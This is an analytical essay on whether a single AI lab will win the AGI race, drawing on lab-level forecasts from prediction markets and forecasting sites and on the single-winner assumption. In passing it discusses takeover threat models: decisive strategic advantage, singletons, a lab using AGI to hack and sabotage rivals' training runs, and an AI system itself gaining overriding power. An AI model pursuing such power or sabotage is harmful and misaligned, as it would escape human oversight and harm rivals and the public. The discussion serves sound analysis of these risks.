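# Will one lab win the AGI race? Lab-level forecasts, measured leads and the single-winner assumption

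## What winning the AGI race could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. One could gain a lead that its rivals never close, or several could reach similar capability close together, with none able to dominate the others (a diffuse outcome). Politicians, investors and journalists commonly describe these efforts as a race in which one winner takes most of the rewards, but that description may be wrong. How likely a single winner looks depends a good deal on what people mean by winning.

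It is hard to say what would count as reaching AGI, because forecasters and market contracts define it differently. Some of the people closest to the work avoid the term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes of "Powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it would probably arrive if scaling laws, the observed link between more computing power and better models, held for another year or two.

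The contenders are frontier developers, or labs, which are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 the three leading labs are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind makes Gemini. All three released new models that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. The blogger thezvi noted OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in *AI #196*, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are behind these three. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the finance writer Pejic (2026) judged that Grok and Meta's Llama models have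 little influence in the market, though Meta's newer agent, Muse, has recently become popular with consumers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow some months behind, often with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Commentators disagree about which labs are still contenders. On 4 December 2026 Pejic counted only Anthropic and Google, arguing that Anthropic's stock-market flotation had given it access to public capital that OpenAI lacks, and that Google owns its chips, cloud and models. Eight days earlier the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had also described a race between two labs, but named Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two labs' best public models were tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.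 Pejic and Parekh named different contenders because Pejic looked at access to money, while Parekh looked at test scores, revenue and valuations.

### Four claims in one word

"Winning" runs together at least four claims about a lab:

1. Being first: the lab reaches AGI before any other.
2. A clear lead: when it does so, the second lab is well behind.
3. Economic dominance: the lab then dominates the economy for years.
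4. Overriding power: the lab gains enough power to override its rivals and states too.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. If Lab A crosses an agreed AGI threshold in March and Lab B crosses it in May, A is first but hardly has a clear lead. If B instead crosses it two years after A, A's lead is clear, but B may spend those years hiring A's staff, studying A's products and raising money. Five years later, the two may be splitting the market and undercutting each other's prices. If B never recovers and A collects most of the profits from AGI for a decade, A would be extraordinarily rich, but it would still have to pay tax and obey court orders, and its government could still ban it from selling abroad or break it up.

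If winning means building AGI first, "one lab will win" is almost a tautology. Some organisation will be first if anyone ever builds AGI, unless two finish together or nobody can agree on the test. The claim would be true even if five labs built AGI in the same year and none earned much from it. The only open question is which lab will be first, and the answer would not show how large its lead would be or what consequences it would have.

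The chatbot market offers a small example of a company being first without staying ahead. OpenAI set off the AI boom with ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2025 its revenue of $13 billion was nearly three times Anthropic's. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reported that for 2026 Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion, while OpenAI expected $35 billion for itself. The true gap may be smaller, because Goldman was the lead bank on Anthropic's flotation and Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI deducts the partners' share. Anthropic gained ground because coding agents replaced chatbots as the biggest source of business, and it was better at them. The example is limited as evidence about AGI, because the ChatGPT of 2022 could do little to help OpenAI build its next model, whereas an AGI could by definition do much of a researcher's work.

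Anyone who expects one lab to win in the fullest sense is betting on a conjunction. Take it as certain that some lab is first, and give each later step an even chance if the step before it has happened. These numbers are invented, but they show how the bet shrinks:

P(clear lead, then dominance, then overriding power) = ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

A lab could skip some of these steps, though. It may come to dominate without being first, as Anthropic's rise past OpenAI suggests on a small scale. It might also skip economic dominance if, soon after reaching AGI, it used its system to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their training runs. A full estimate would have to add the probabilities of such routes to the 12.5%.

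### Decisive advantages and singletons

Writers have terms for the stronger claims. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A decisive economic advantage, a term from RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), is a self-reinforcing early lead in AGI, so that the gap widens and the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

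Whether a technology gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage depends on the holder's situation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, an AGI that could overpower the institutions of 2020 might fail against rivals defending themselves with systems only a few months less capable. The same entry says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a dominator may need to be safe from every present and future attack. A lab could therefore be capable of causing a catastrophe but far from able to dominate the world.

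Whoever gains such an advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, from 1945 to 1949, and no American world government followed. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a postwar plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed once Stalin recognised that the Western powers could outvote him on the Security Council. The advantage may not have been decisive, since the early arsenal was tiny and the Soviet Union had just survived losing vast territory and much of its army. But if it was decisive, the Americans chose not to press it. Bostrom, in the magazine's account, thinks that many of the reasons for such restraint would not apply to an artificial system. People are wary of staking all they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a machine may have no such aversion. The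 system might then hold the overriding power instead of the lab that built it, and it would be strange to say that the lab had won.

A singleton could be many things besides a victorious lab. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads because those who follow it favour one another. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This is a forecast about the very long run, and a singleton created by a treaty would fulfil it as well as one created by a company. He named a breakthrough in AI as one possible route. An agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and better surveillance might then make its position permanent. The strongest versions of the race framing assume this route.

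### Who talks of a race

Heads of state use the framing most bluntly. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever masters AI will rule the world. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". He was answering a question about whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, so the race was his reason for caution about both. At the White House on 29 September, he went further and described a contest with China that would have only a winner and a loser, according to the Russian agency dispatch *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). His government had just agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which would be odd if second place were worth nothing.

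*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) observes that the labs publicly dislike the word "race" but race anyway. It lists what they are racing towards: AGI, self-improving AI, talent, the best models, or simply the models that score best on tests. The list mixes different kinds of goals, but it is probably accurate. A lab that hires the best researchers this year may not top a public ranking next year, and neither achievement would amount to AGI.

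Anthropic's chief executive uses "race" in two ways in one essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November against halting development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Among companies, he hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which each copies the others' safety practices. He denied that this means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He conceded that a company at the front can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but that its being there also speeds up the whole field.

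OpenAI has moved further from the framing, at least on paper. In September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headed their report on the company, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, with the line that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they want a competitive field with room for many successful companies, not a contest from which "one company should emerge as the sole winner". This is a preference, which they could hold while fearing that a sole winner will emerge anyway. It is also convenient for a company that had just lost its lead in revenue, though that does not make it insincere.

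### Several races, and two kinds of runner

Heather West, who leads the geotechnology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO in October 2026 that there are three AI races rather than one. The United States wants the most capable models, China wants the most people around the world using its models, and Europe wants to write the rules. In her view, each is winning the race it chose. She said Chinese models remain four to eight months behind the American frontier but are cheaper and good enough for most tasks, and that customers who run them on their own machines need not fear that Washington will cut them off. Asked what the prize was, she answered "World domination?" and added that she seriously thought this was part of the theory. If she could win only one race, she would choose the spread of models over their capability, because she sees no point in building a model that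 nobody uses.

West's scheme is a little too permissive, since any competitor can be winning if each may choose its own race. It also does not show that the races matter equally. If the most capable model would let its owner overtake everyone in adoption and rule-making too, the capability race would be the only one that mattered. The economist Jason Furman goes further than West and denies that the contest has a finish line. Still, her point applies to companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each claim to be ahead in something. OpenAI's ChatGPT leads among consumers, with 1.2 billion weekly users by Mint's figures. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, according to figures Pejic cites from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. Google can distribute Gemini through its search engine and phone operating system.

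Any claim that someone leads the race should specify in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Bauschard (2026) raised these questions about Amodei's warnings on China in *The Race to What?* He also asked how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI grew powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he added, it is unclear why the country that built it should expect to stay in control. He was writing about states, but the same questions apply to a lab, which starts with far less than a state because it has no army or territory and often rents its computers.

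The race between countries and the race between labs can also have different outcomes. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimated in his November essay that the leading American labs are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If those gaps last until AGI, three American companies might have it before any Chinese one. An American president could then claim victory, although no single lab would have won. Alternatively, one lab might outrun all the others and its government might then take charge of the work, which would give the state the advantage and make the lab its supplier. Trump's remarks about beating China are therefore evidence for a single winning lab only if there is a separate reason to think that one American company would hold the lead alone.

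## What forecasters say about which lab will be first

Several forecasting sites publish probabilities for individual labs. Few of these are about AGI, although newspapers and newsletters sometimes report them as odds on who will win the AI race. Most of the money is bet on which company's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month, and much less is bet on whether a company will claim to have built AGI. Only dozens of people have forecast who will develop AGI first, and none of them staked real money.

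Most of the numbers come from four platforms. On Metaculus, members enter probabilities and the site combines them into a community forecast. Manifold runs markets in play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. A Kalshi or Polymarket contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 68 cents implies a chance of about 68%. This is approximate because buyers and sellers quote different prices, and the prices of rival outcomes can add up to more than $1.

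### Developing AGI first

Forecasters answer a first-to-AGI question by dividing 100% among the organisations that might develop AGI first. The main example is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened on 7 August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has led on each date in the table below. Anthropic overtook OpenAI between November 2025 and June 2026, when forecasters gave Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. Most of Anthropic's gain came from the smaller options, since Alphabet fell by only two points and OpenAI hardly moved. The June forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, and Google's Gemini 4 models.

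Manifold's users write their own markets and set the rules. One of these markets, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, counts a system as human-level AGI if it performs as well as professionals earning up to the median salary for their job, in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. The system does not need a body. If AI researchers widely agree that AGI has arrived, their consensus overrides this test. The winner must also be the first to show its system publicly, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other evidence that people can check. When two organisations work together, the one that leads the research wins, so Anthropic would still win if Meta bought it but only provided funding.

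Voting on that market closes at the end of 2029. If nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whoever has made the most progress towards it. A trader who backs Google can therefore win even if AGI is still decades away.

| Platform | Date | Google / Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | All others | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | April 2025 | 20% | 31% (with Microsoft) | 16% | 33% | 51 |
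| Metaculus | August 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 61 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 61 |
| Manifold | November 2025 | 24% | 29% (with Microsoft) | 12% | 35% | 60 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 78 |

The "all others" column includes some sizeable shares. In November 2025 Manifold's traders gave 10% to xAI or another of Elon Musk's ventures and 9% to a government or group of governments. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave 10.5% to "Other", a developer outside the named options.

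Manifold hosts several markets on the subject, and they do not always agree. Around December 2025 a reporter for The Information found that two of them favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first, although OpenAI had led the market in the table a few weeks earlier. Some markets are settled by one person's opinion. The creator of *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* promised to judge subjectively, based on the models he or she could use. In April 2025 traders in that market gave OpenAI 32%, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%.

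Forecasters are much more interested in when AGI will arrive than in who will build it. By 26 October 2026, 98 people had answered the first-to-AGI question on Metaculus, while about 1,900 had forecast the date of the first general AI system. The median forecast for that date was 8 November 2030, about two years earlier than the median in June, and the central range ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

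### Announcing it

An announcement contract pays if a company says it has achieved AGI, whether or not anyone believes it. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from the crypto wallet Solflare, gives the rules of Kalshi's contract on OpenAI. The contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has achieved AGI, and Kalshi will consult only OpenAI as a source.

Polymarket has a similar contract that runs to the end of 2026. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), it pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI. Official information is the primary evidence, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts, and the contract has no rule for when the two conflict. ClearMarket, which grades contracts on how clearly their outcomes can be decided, gave this one a C. By 3 June 2026, the contract's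 trading volume had reached only about $78,000.

Kalshi also has a contract on whether any company will make the claim, and its wording, as given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, is stricter. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. A private company can qualify only if at least two of the business news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile, which rules out unknown start-ups. Kalshi forbids anyone with material inside information from trading.

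| Contract | Date of price | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Kalshi (Solflare) | Late January 2026 | – | 23% | – | 40% | – |
| OpenAI, Kalshi (Solflare) | April 2026 | 15% | 26% | – | 44% | – |
| OpenAI, Polymarket (ClearMarket) | 3 June 2026 | 12% | – | – | – | – |
| Any company, Kalshi (Solflare) | June 2026 | – | – | 64% | 71% | 73% |

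In June, Kalshi's traders thought it more likely than not that some company would claim AGI by the end of 2028. They put the chance of a claim by the end of 2030 only nine percentage points higher. The odds of OpenAI making a claim during 2026 had barely changed since around December 2025, when The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% on the two exchanges.

In May 2026, traders in the Manifold market *AI Singularity (props)* gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a 14% chance each of officially claiming AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. The market's rules let each lab use its own definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The market had only 11 participants, and an AI system wrote the rules and manages the market.

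Some questions of this type have already resolved. In December 2024, RyanBeck (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* By November 2025, 371 forecasters had taken part and the community forecast stood at 1%. Metaculus' tournament version, which has the same title, resolved No, as did a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of releasing it.

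A harder case came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), he left the judgement to his audience but added that he personally thought "we're there". Neither remark explicitly states that OpenAI has achieved AGI, as Kalshi's any-company contract requires. Polymarket's wording is looser, and Brockman is certainly an official representative, but his personal opinion may not count as a company announcement. Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) was still advertising what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. The headline remark by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would not satisfy the any-company contract either unless he claimed that Nvidia had built the system.

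OpenAI once had a financial reason to claim it had reached AGI. Under its earlier deal with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments. The companies changed the terms on 27 April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of progress in the technology.

### Topping a public ranking

Leaderboard contracts attract far more money. They pay if a company's model ranks first on a named public ranking on a set date, usually the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly LM Arena. Lance's *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains how Arena builds its ranking. A visitor compares answers from two unnamed models, picks the better one and then learns which models wrote them. Arena feeds these votes into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method much like the Elo ratings in chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a score more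 than beating a weak one. On the usual chess scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the gap between their scores, s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

On 24 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,539 points, ahead of Google's Argon with 1,528. If Arena's points follow the Elo scale used in chess, voters would prefer Carbon to Argon about 51.6% of the time. The contracts pay the same whether a model leads by one point or a hundred.

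Kalshi's main 2026 contract is on which company will have the top-ranked model on 31 December. The rules in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* use Arena's leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for features such as an answer's length and formatting. If two models tie for first, the one with the higher Arena score wins, followed by the one with more votes, then the one released earlier.

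Traders on this contract favoured Gemini in January. By mid-February, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Octagon AI showed Claude leading, and Claude's price was higher at each later date in the table. Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* listed Claude at 59% in May. Dashes in the table mark figures the source omits.

| Date in 2026 | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | Grok | Traded so far | Source |
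|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | – | 51% | – | 24% | $0.5 million | Solflare |
| Early February | 21% | 48% | 14% | 19% | – | Octagon AI |
| Mid-February | 41% | 29% | 20% | 14% | – | Octagon AI |
| April | 51% | 26% | 15% | – | – | Solflare |
| May | 59% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 7.2% | $3.6 million | Prediction Hunt |
| 14 August | 66.2% | – | 14.5% | 9.4% | $8.7 million | Lance |

The mid-February prices, including those for minor candidates, add up to 109%, so each price slightly overstates the chance traders gave that company. The August prices predate Google's return to the top of the leaderboard in October.

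Polymarket also has a year-end contract, with some different rules. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* break a complete tie by alphabetical order of company name, which would put Anthropic ahead of Google and OpenAI. In June 2026, Polymarket had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15%, OpenAI at 11% and xAI at 2.5%, on trading volume of only about $11,600. On 29 July, Google was at 12%, OpenAI at 9% and xAI at 3%, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?*

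Polymarket's monthly contracts attract much more trading. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists their results from August 2025 to October 2026, along with trading volumes that total about $202 million. Google won the first six months, Anthropic won every month from February to September 2026, and Google won again in October. OpenAI won none. Trading peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4 million by October 2026.

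Prices set months ahead have sometimes been badly wrong. In December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and 65% at the end of June. Anthropic won both. Traders did better closer to the date. On 13 October 2026, they gave Google a 70% chance for that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型競賽白熱化* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Google won. For November they were almost certain of Google, giving it 97.25% on the 24th and Anthropic 1.45%, with three Google models at the top of the leaderboard. DeFi Rate had no December prices from either exchange.

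Kalshi's monthly contracts name a particular model, so a bet on Google's Carbon loses if Google's Argon finishes first. On Polymarket, a bet on Google would win with either model. A company can also win with a model that Kalshi has not listed, so adding up the prices of the Claude contracts does not give Anthropic's chance of winning. In July, September and October 2026, all of Kalshi's contracts settled at No because none of the listed models came first. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket checks it at noon, so a change between those times could give them different results.

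Another type of contract can have several winners, because each company needs only to reach first place at some point before the deadline, so the companies' probabilities can add up to more than 100%. In Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, traders in May 2026 gave Google 77%, OpenAI 41% and xAI 21%.

Which lab leads also depends on the ranking. In mid-November, while Google led Arena, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Kalshi also has a contract on coding, which it will settle on 31 December using the coding average from LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions. In late August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents, while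 an eight-member panel gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel gave another 9.5% to companies that Kalshi had not listed, and if one of those wins, all nine contracts pay nothing.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had no money at stake when they answered *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize artificial general intelligence competition?* When the question closed in November 2025, they narrowly favoured OpenAI, at 29%, over "Another organization", at 28%. The correct answer was "Another organization". Google, at 17%, was the only other option in double figures.

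### The kind of winner, and what comes after

Metaculus also asks what sort of organisation will develop AGI. On 26 October 2026 its forecasters gave 87% to a group within a for-profit corporation (129 forecasters) and 11% to one within a government project (97 forecasters). The figures were similar in about October 2024, at 89% and 10%. At that time, forecasters also gave 10% to a non-profit corporation and 4% to a university (MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*). The four 2024 figures add up to 113% because they come from separate yes-or-no questions with different forecasters, and because the categories can overlap. For example, a non-profit can control a for-profit company, as OpenAI's does.

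A government might also step in before a private lab builds AGI. In November 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. In October 2026 their median date for the launch of an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects was February 2028, with a central range from July 2026 to July 2033. Such a programme might not be the first to build AGI, or even take over the private labs' work.

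Only a few questions reach the stronger meanings of winning. The closest to economic dominance is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024), which opened in July 2024. The title sets no threshold for "dominate", such as a share of world output. The community forecast has always been low:

| Date | Chance that one AI company dominates | Forecasters |
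|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 7% | 32 |
| July 2025 | 3% | 58 |
| November 2025 | 6% | 70 |
| June 2026 | 5% | 78 |

The headline figure is a median, so it doesn't show that forecasters disagreed. In October 2024 the mean was 14.1%, twice the median, so a minority must have thought dominance much more likely than the rest did. In July 2025, when the median had dropped to 3%, Metaculus still displayed a range of 1% to 14%.

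The question closest to overriding power is will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* Forecasters gave this a 6% chance in November 2025 and 5% in June 2026, about the same as economic dominance, although a company could presumably dominate an economy without an army. Another question concerns a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In October 2026, 41 forecasters gave a 1% chance that such a clause will have taken effect within five years of AGI. They may doubt that profits will grow that large, or that any company will have signed a binding clause.

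## What the lab-specific prices show and what they leave open

Forecasters' probabilities for which lab will develop AGI first must add up to 100%, and the first lab counts as the winner whether it leads by a day or a decade. Alphabet's 33% on Metaculus in June 2026 is therefore an estimate of its chance of being first. It doesn't measure how far behind the other labs will be, and the chance of a single dominant winner depends mostly on that gap.

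### Two forecasters who agree by accident

Two well-informed forecasters could both give Alphabet a 33% chance of building AGI first, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 22% and everyone else 19%, yet disagree about how far ahead the winner will be. One might think the first lab to build AGI will use it to speed up its own research so much that no rival will catch up for ten years. She cannot tell which lab it will be, so she sets her odds by weighing chips, staff and money. The other might think the leading labs are working on much the same ideas and will all reach AGI within six weeks of each other, in an order that depends on accidents such as a failed training run or a slow safety review. He gives Alphabet slightly better odds because he reckons it can best afford a second attempt.

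If Anthropic then builds AGI first, both forecasters earn the same score. They never discover that she thought a dominant lab almost certain and he thought it almost impossible, because nobody asked them what would happen after the first lab arrived. The missing quantity is the second factor in this sum:

P(some lab is first and then dominates) = Σ P(lab is first) × P(lab dominates, given that it is first)

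The sum covers all the labs, so each forecaster's total equals the probability they assign to the first lab dominating, whichever lab that is. This might be 90% for the runaway forecaster and 1% for the photo-finish forecaster.

The second factor can also vary from lab to lab. Someone might think that Alphabet, with its own chips and cloud, could turn a first place into dominance more easily than the others could. The conditional chances in this table are invented:

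| Lab | First | Dominates if first | First and dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 33% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 5% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Everyone else | 19% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | – | 5.9% |

A change of favourite hardly affects the chance that some lab will dominate. If Anthropic and Alphabet swapped their chances of being first, that chance would fall only from 5.9% to 5.5%. It would double if each lab's chance of dominating, given that it was first, doubled.

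Real forecasts can fill in part of the sum. In June 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that one AI company will dominate the world economy five years after AGI. Multiplying this by Alphabet's chance of being first gives

33.1% × 5% ≈ 1.7%

as a rough chance that Alphabet will be first and then dominate. The multiplication takes a lot for granted. Each question had 78 forecasters, but they need not be the same 78 people, and the two questions may define AGI differently. The dominant company also need not be the one that was first. If it were only half the time, Alphabet's figure would drop to about 0.8%.

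The calculation also assumes that Alphabet is no better than other labs at turning a first place into dominance. If instead only Alphabet could dominate, and only by coming first, the whole 5% would be Alphabet's, and its chance of dominating once it was first would be about 15% (5 ÷ 33.1). So the two forecasts together allow Alphabet's chance of coming first and dominating to be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The upper limit is itself uncertain, because the 5% is a median, and in October 2024 the mean answer to the dominance question was twice the median.

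Repeating the multiplication for every lab and adding up the results gives 5% again. The lab-specific shares divide the chance of dominance among the labs without changing the total. The dominance forecast is therefore a better guide to whether there will be a single winner than all the first-to-AGI shares combined.

### About four contenders

The shares measure how unsure forecasters are about which lab will be first. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the effective number of contenders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four labs with 25% each give a value of 4, while one lab with 97% and another with 3% give about 1.06.

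For the June shares on Metaculus, the sum is

0.331² + 0.264² + 0.216² + 0.105² + two small shares ≈ 0.24

and 1 ÷ 0.24 is about 4.2. The two small options had 8.4% between them, and it makes little difference how they divided it. "Other", at 10.5%, counts here as one contender. Treating it as many tiny ones would raise the result to about 4.4.

Economists use the same formula to count the effective number of firms in an industry, where a result of four means that customers are buying from several firms at once. Here, a result of four does not mean that several labs will finish close together. The runaway forecaster and the photo-finish forecaster both have about four contenders, although the runaway forecaster expects three of them to fall hopelessly behind. A result close to one would not imply a large lead either, because a lab that was certain to win would have a share of 100% whether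 it finished a week or ten years ahead of its rivals.

### How far to trust the numbers

The risk that the 78 forecasters share the same errors is a bigger problem than their small number. If their estimates for Alphabet typically differed from the average by 15 percentage points, the random error in the average would be about 1.7 points (15 ÷ √78), much less than Alphabet's lead of 6.7 points over Anthropic. But the forecasters are volunteers who read the same news and can read each other's comments. If they all overrate the value of Google's chips, adding another thousand people like them would not correct the error.

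Turning a market price into a probability is a further problem. HR NEWS's newsletter *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) cites the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, as saying that people generally take the price in a liquid market, where large trades barely move the price, to reflect traders' collective view of the odds. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 is hardly liquid. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* shows that 504 traders had used it by mid-June, and that the 25 latest trades covered six days and totaled about $280. At the same time, a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had drawn $1.82 million, about 23 times the OpenAI contract's total since it opened.

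Even a busy market's price need not equal the average belief of its traders. The economists Charles Manski, and Justin Wolfers with Eric Zitzewitz, took up this problem in 2006. A simple case shows how it arises. Suppose that all traders have the same budget, care only about their expected profit and stake everything they have. A contract trades at 12 cents. Everyone who puts the chance above 12% spends the whole budget on Yes, and everyone else spends it on No, at 88 cents. Every Yes contract needs a No contract to match it, and the numbers balance only if 12% of the traders are on the Yes side. Those traders may believe anything from 12% to 100%, and the rest anything from 0% to 12%, so the limits for the average belief are

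lowest: 0.12 × 12% + 0.88 × 0% ≈ 1.4%

highest: 0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 12% ≈ 22.6%

The range is narrower when traders are more cautious. If they all choose their stakes to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Few people stake everything on one contract, so 12% is probably a fair guide to this weighted average in the OpenAI market. Some of the money in that market came from people selling contracts for a dollar or two.

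Elections give some evidence of how accurate such odds are. HR NEWS describes a study by Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog group, of Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 primary elections. In the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied. If the same bias applied to AI contracts, a lab at 12% would have a chance of nearly 16%. The bias may not apply there, and this is a single analysis by an advocacy group, but the finding is a reason to give little weight to small differences between outsiders.

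### Why nobody bets much on the distant future

Suppose that an exchange sold a contract paying $1 if Alphabet is first to AGI, and that everyone agreed on a 33% chance. In June the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of AGI was December 2032, so a buyer might have to wait about seven years for the money. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the most she should pay is

$0.33 ÷ 1.05⁷ ≈ $0.23

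Anyone who read this price as a probability would underestimate Alphabet by ten points.

In practice there might be no price at all. On an exchange such as Polymarket, a Yes buyer and a No buyer together put up the $1 that one of them will collect. The No buyer has a 67% chance of winning but faces the same wait, so he should pay at most 48 cents. Together they would put up 71 cents, which is 29 cents short. Unless the exchange pays interest on deposits, buyers will trade only if their estimates differ by at least 41 percentage points. A seven-year market on this question would therefore attract mainly people with extreme opinions.

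Traders dislike even short waits. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* records a trader who sold 1,750 No contracts at 99.9 cents each, giving up $1.75 of the full payout, presumably to have the money at once. Forecasters on Metaculus deposit nothing, so the wait for a payout does not lower their 33% forecast. Traders' dislike of waiting helps explain why the best-known forecast of which lab will reach AGI first comes from a site where forecasters don't bet money.

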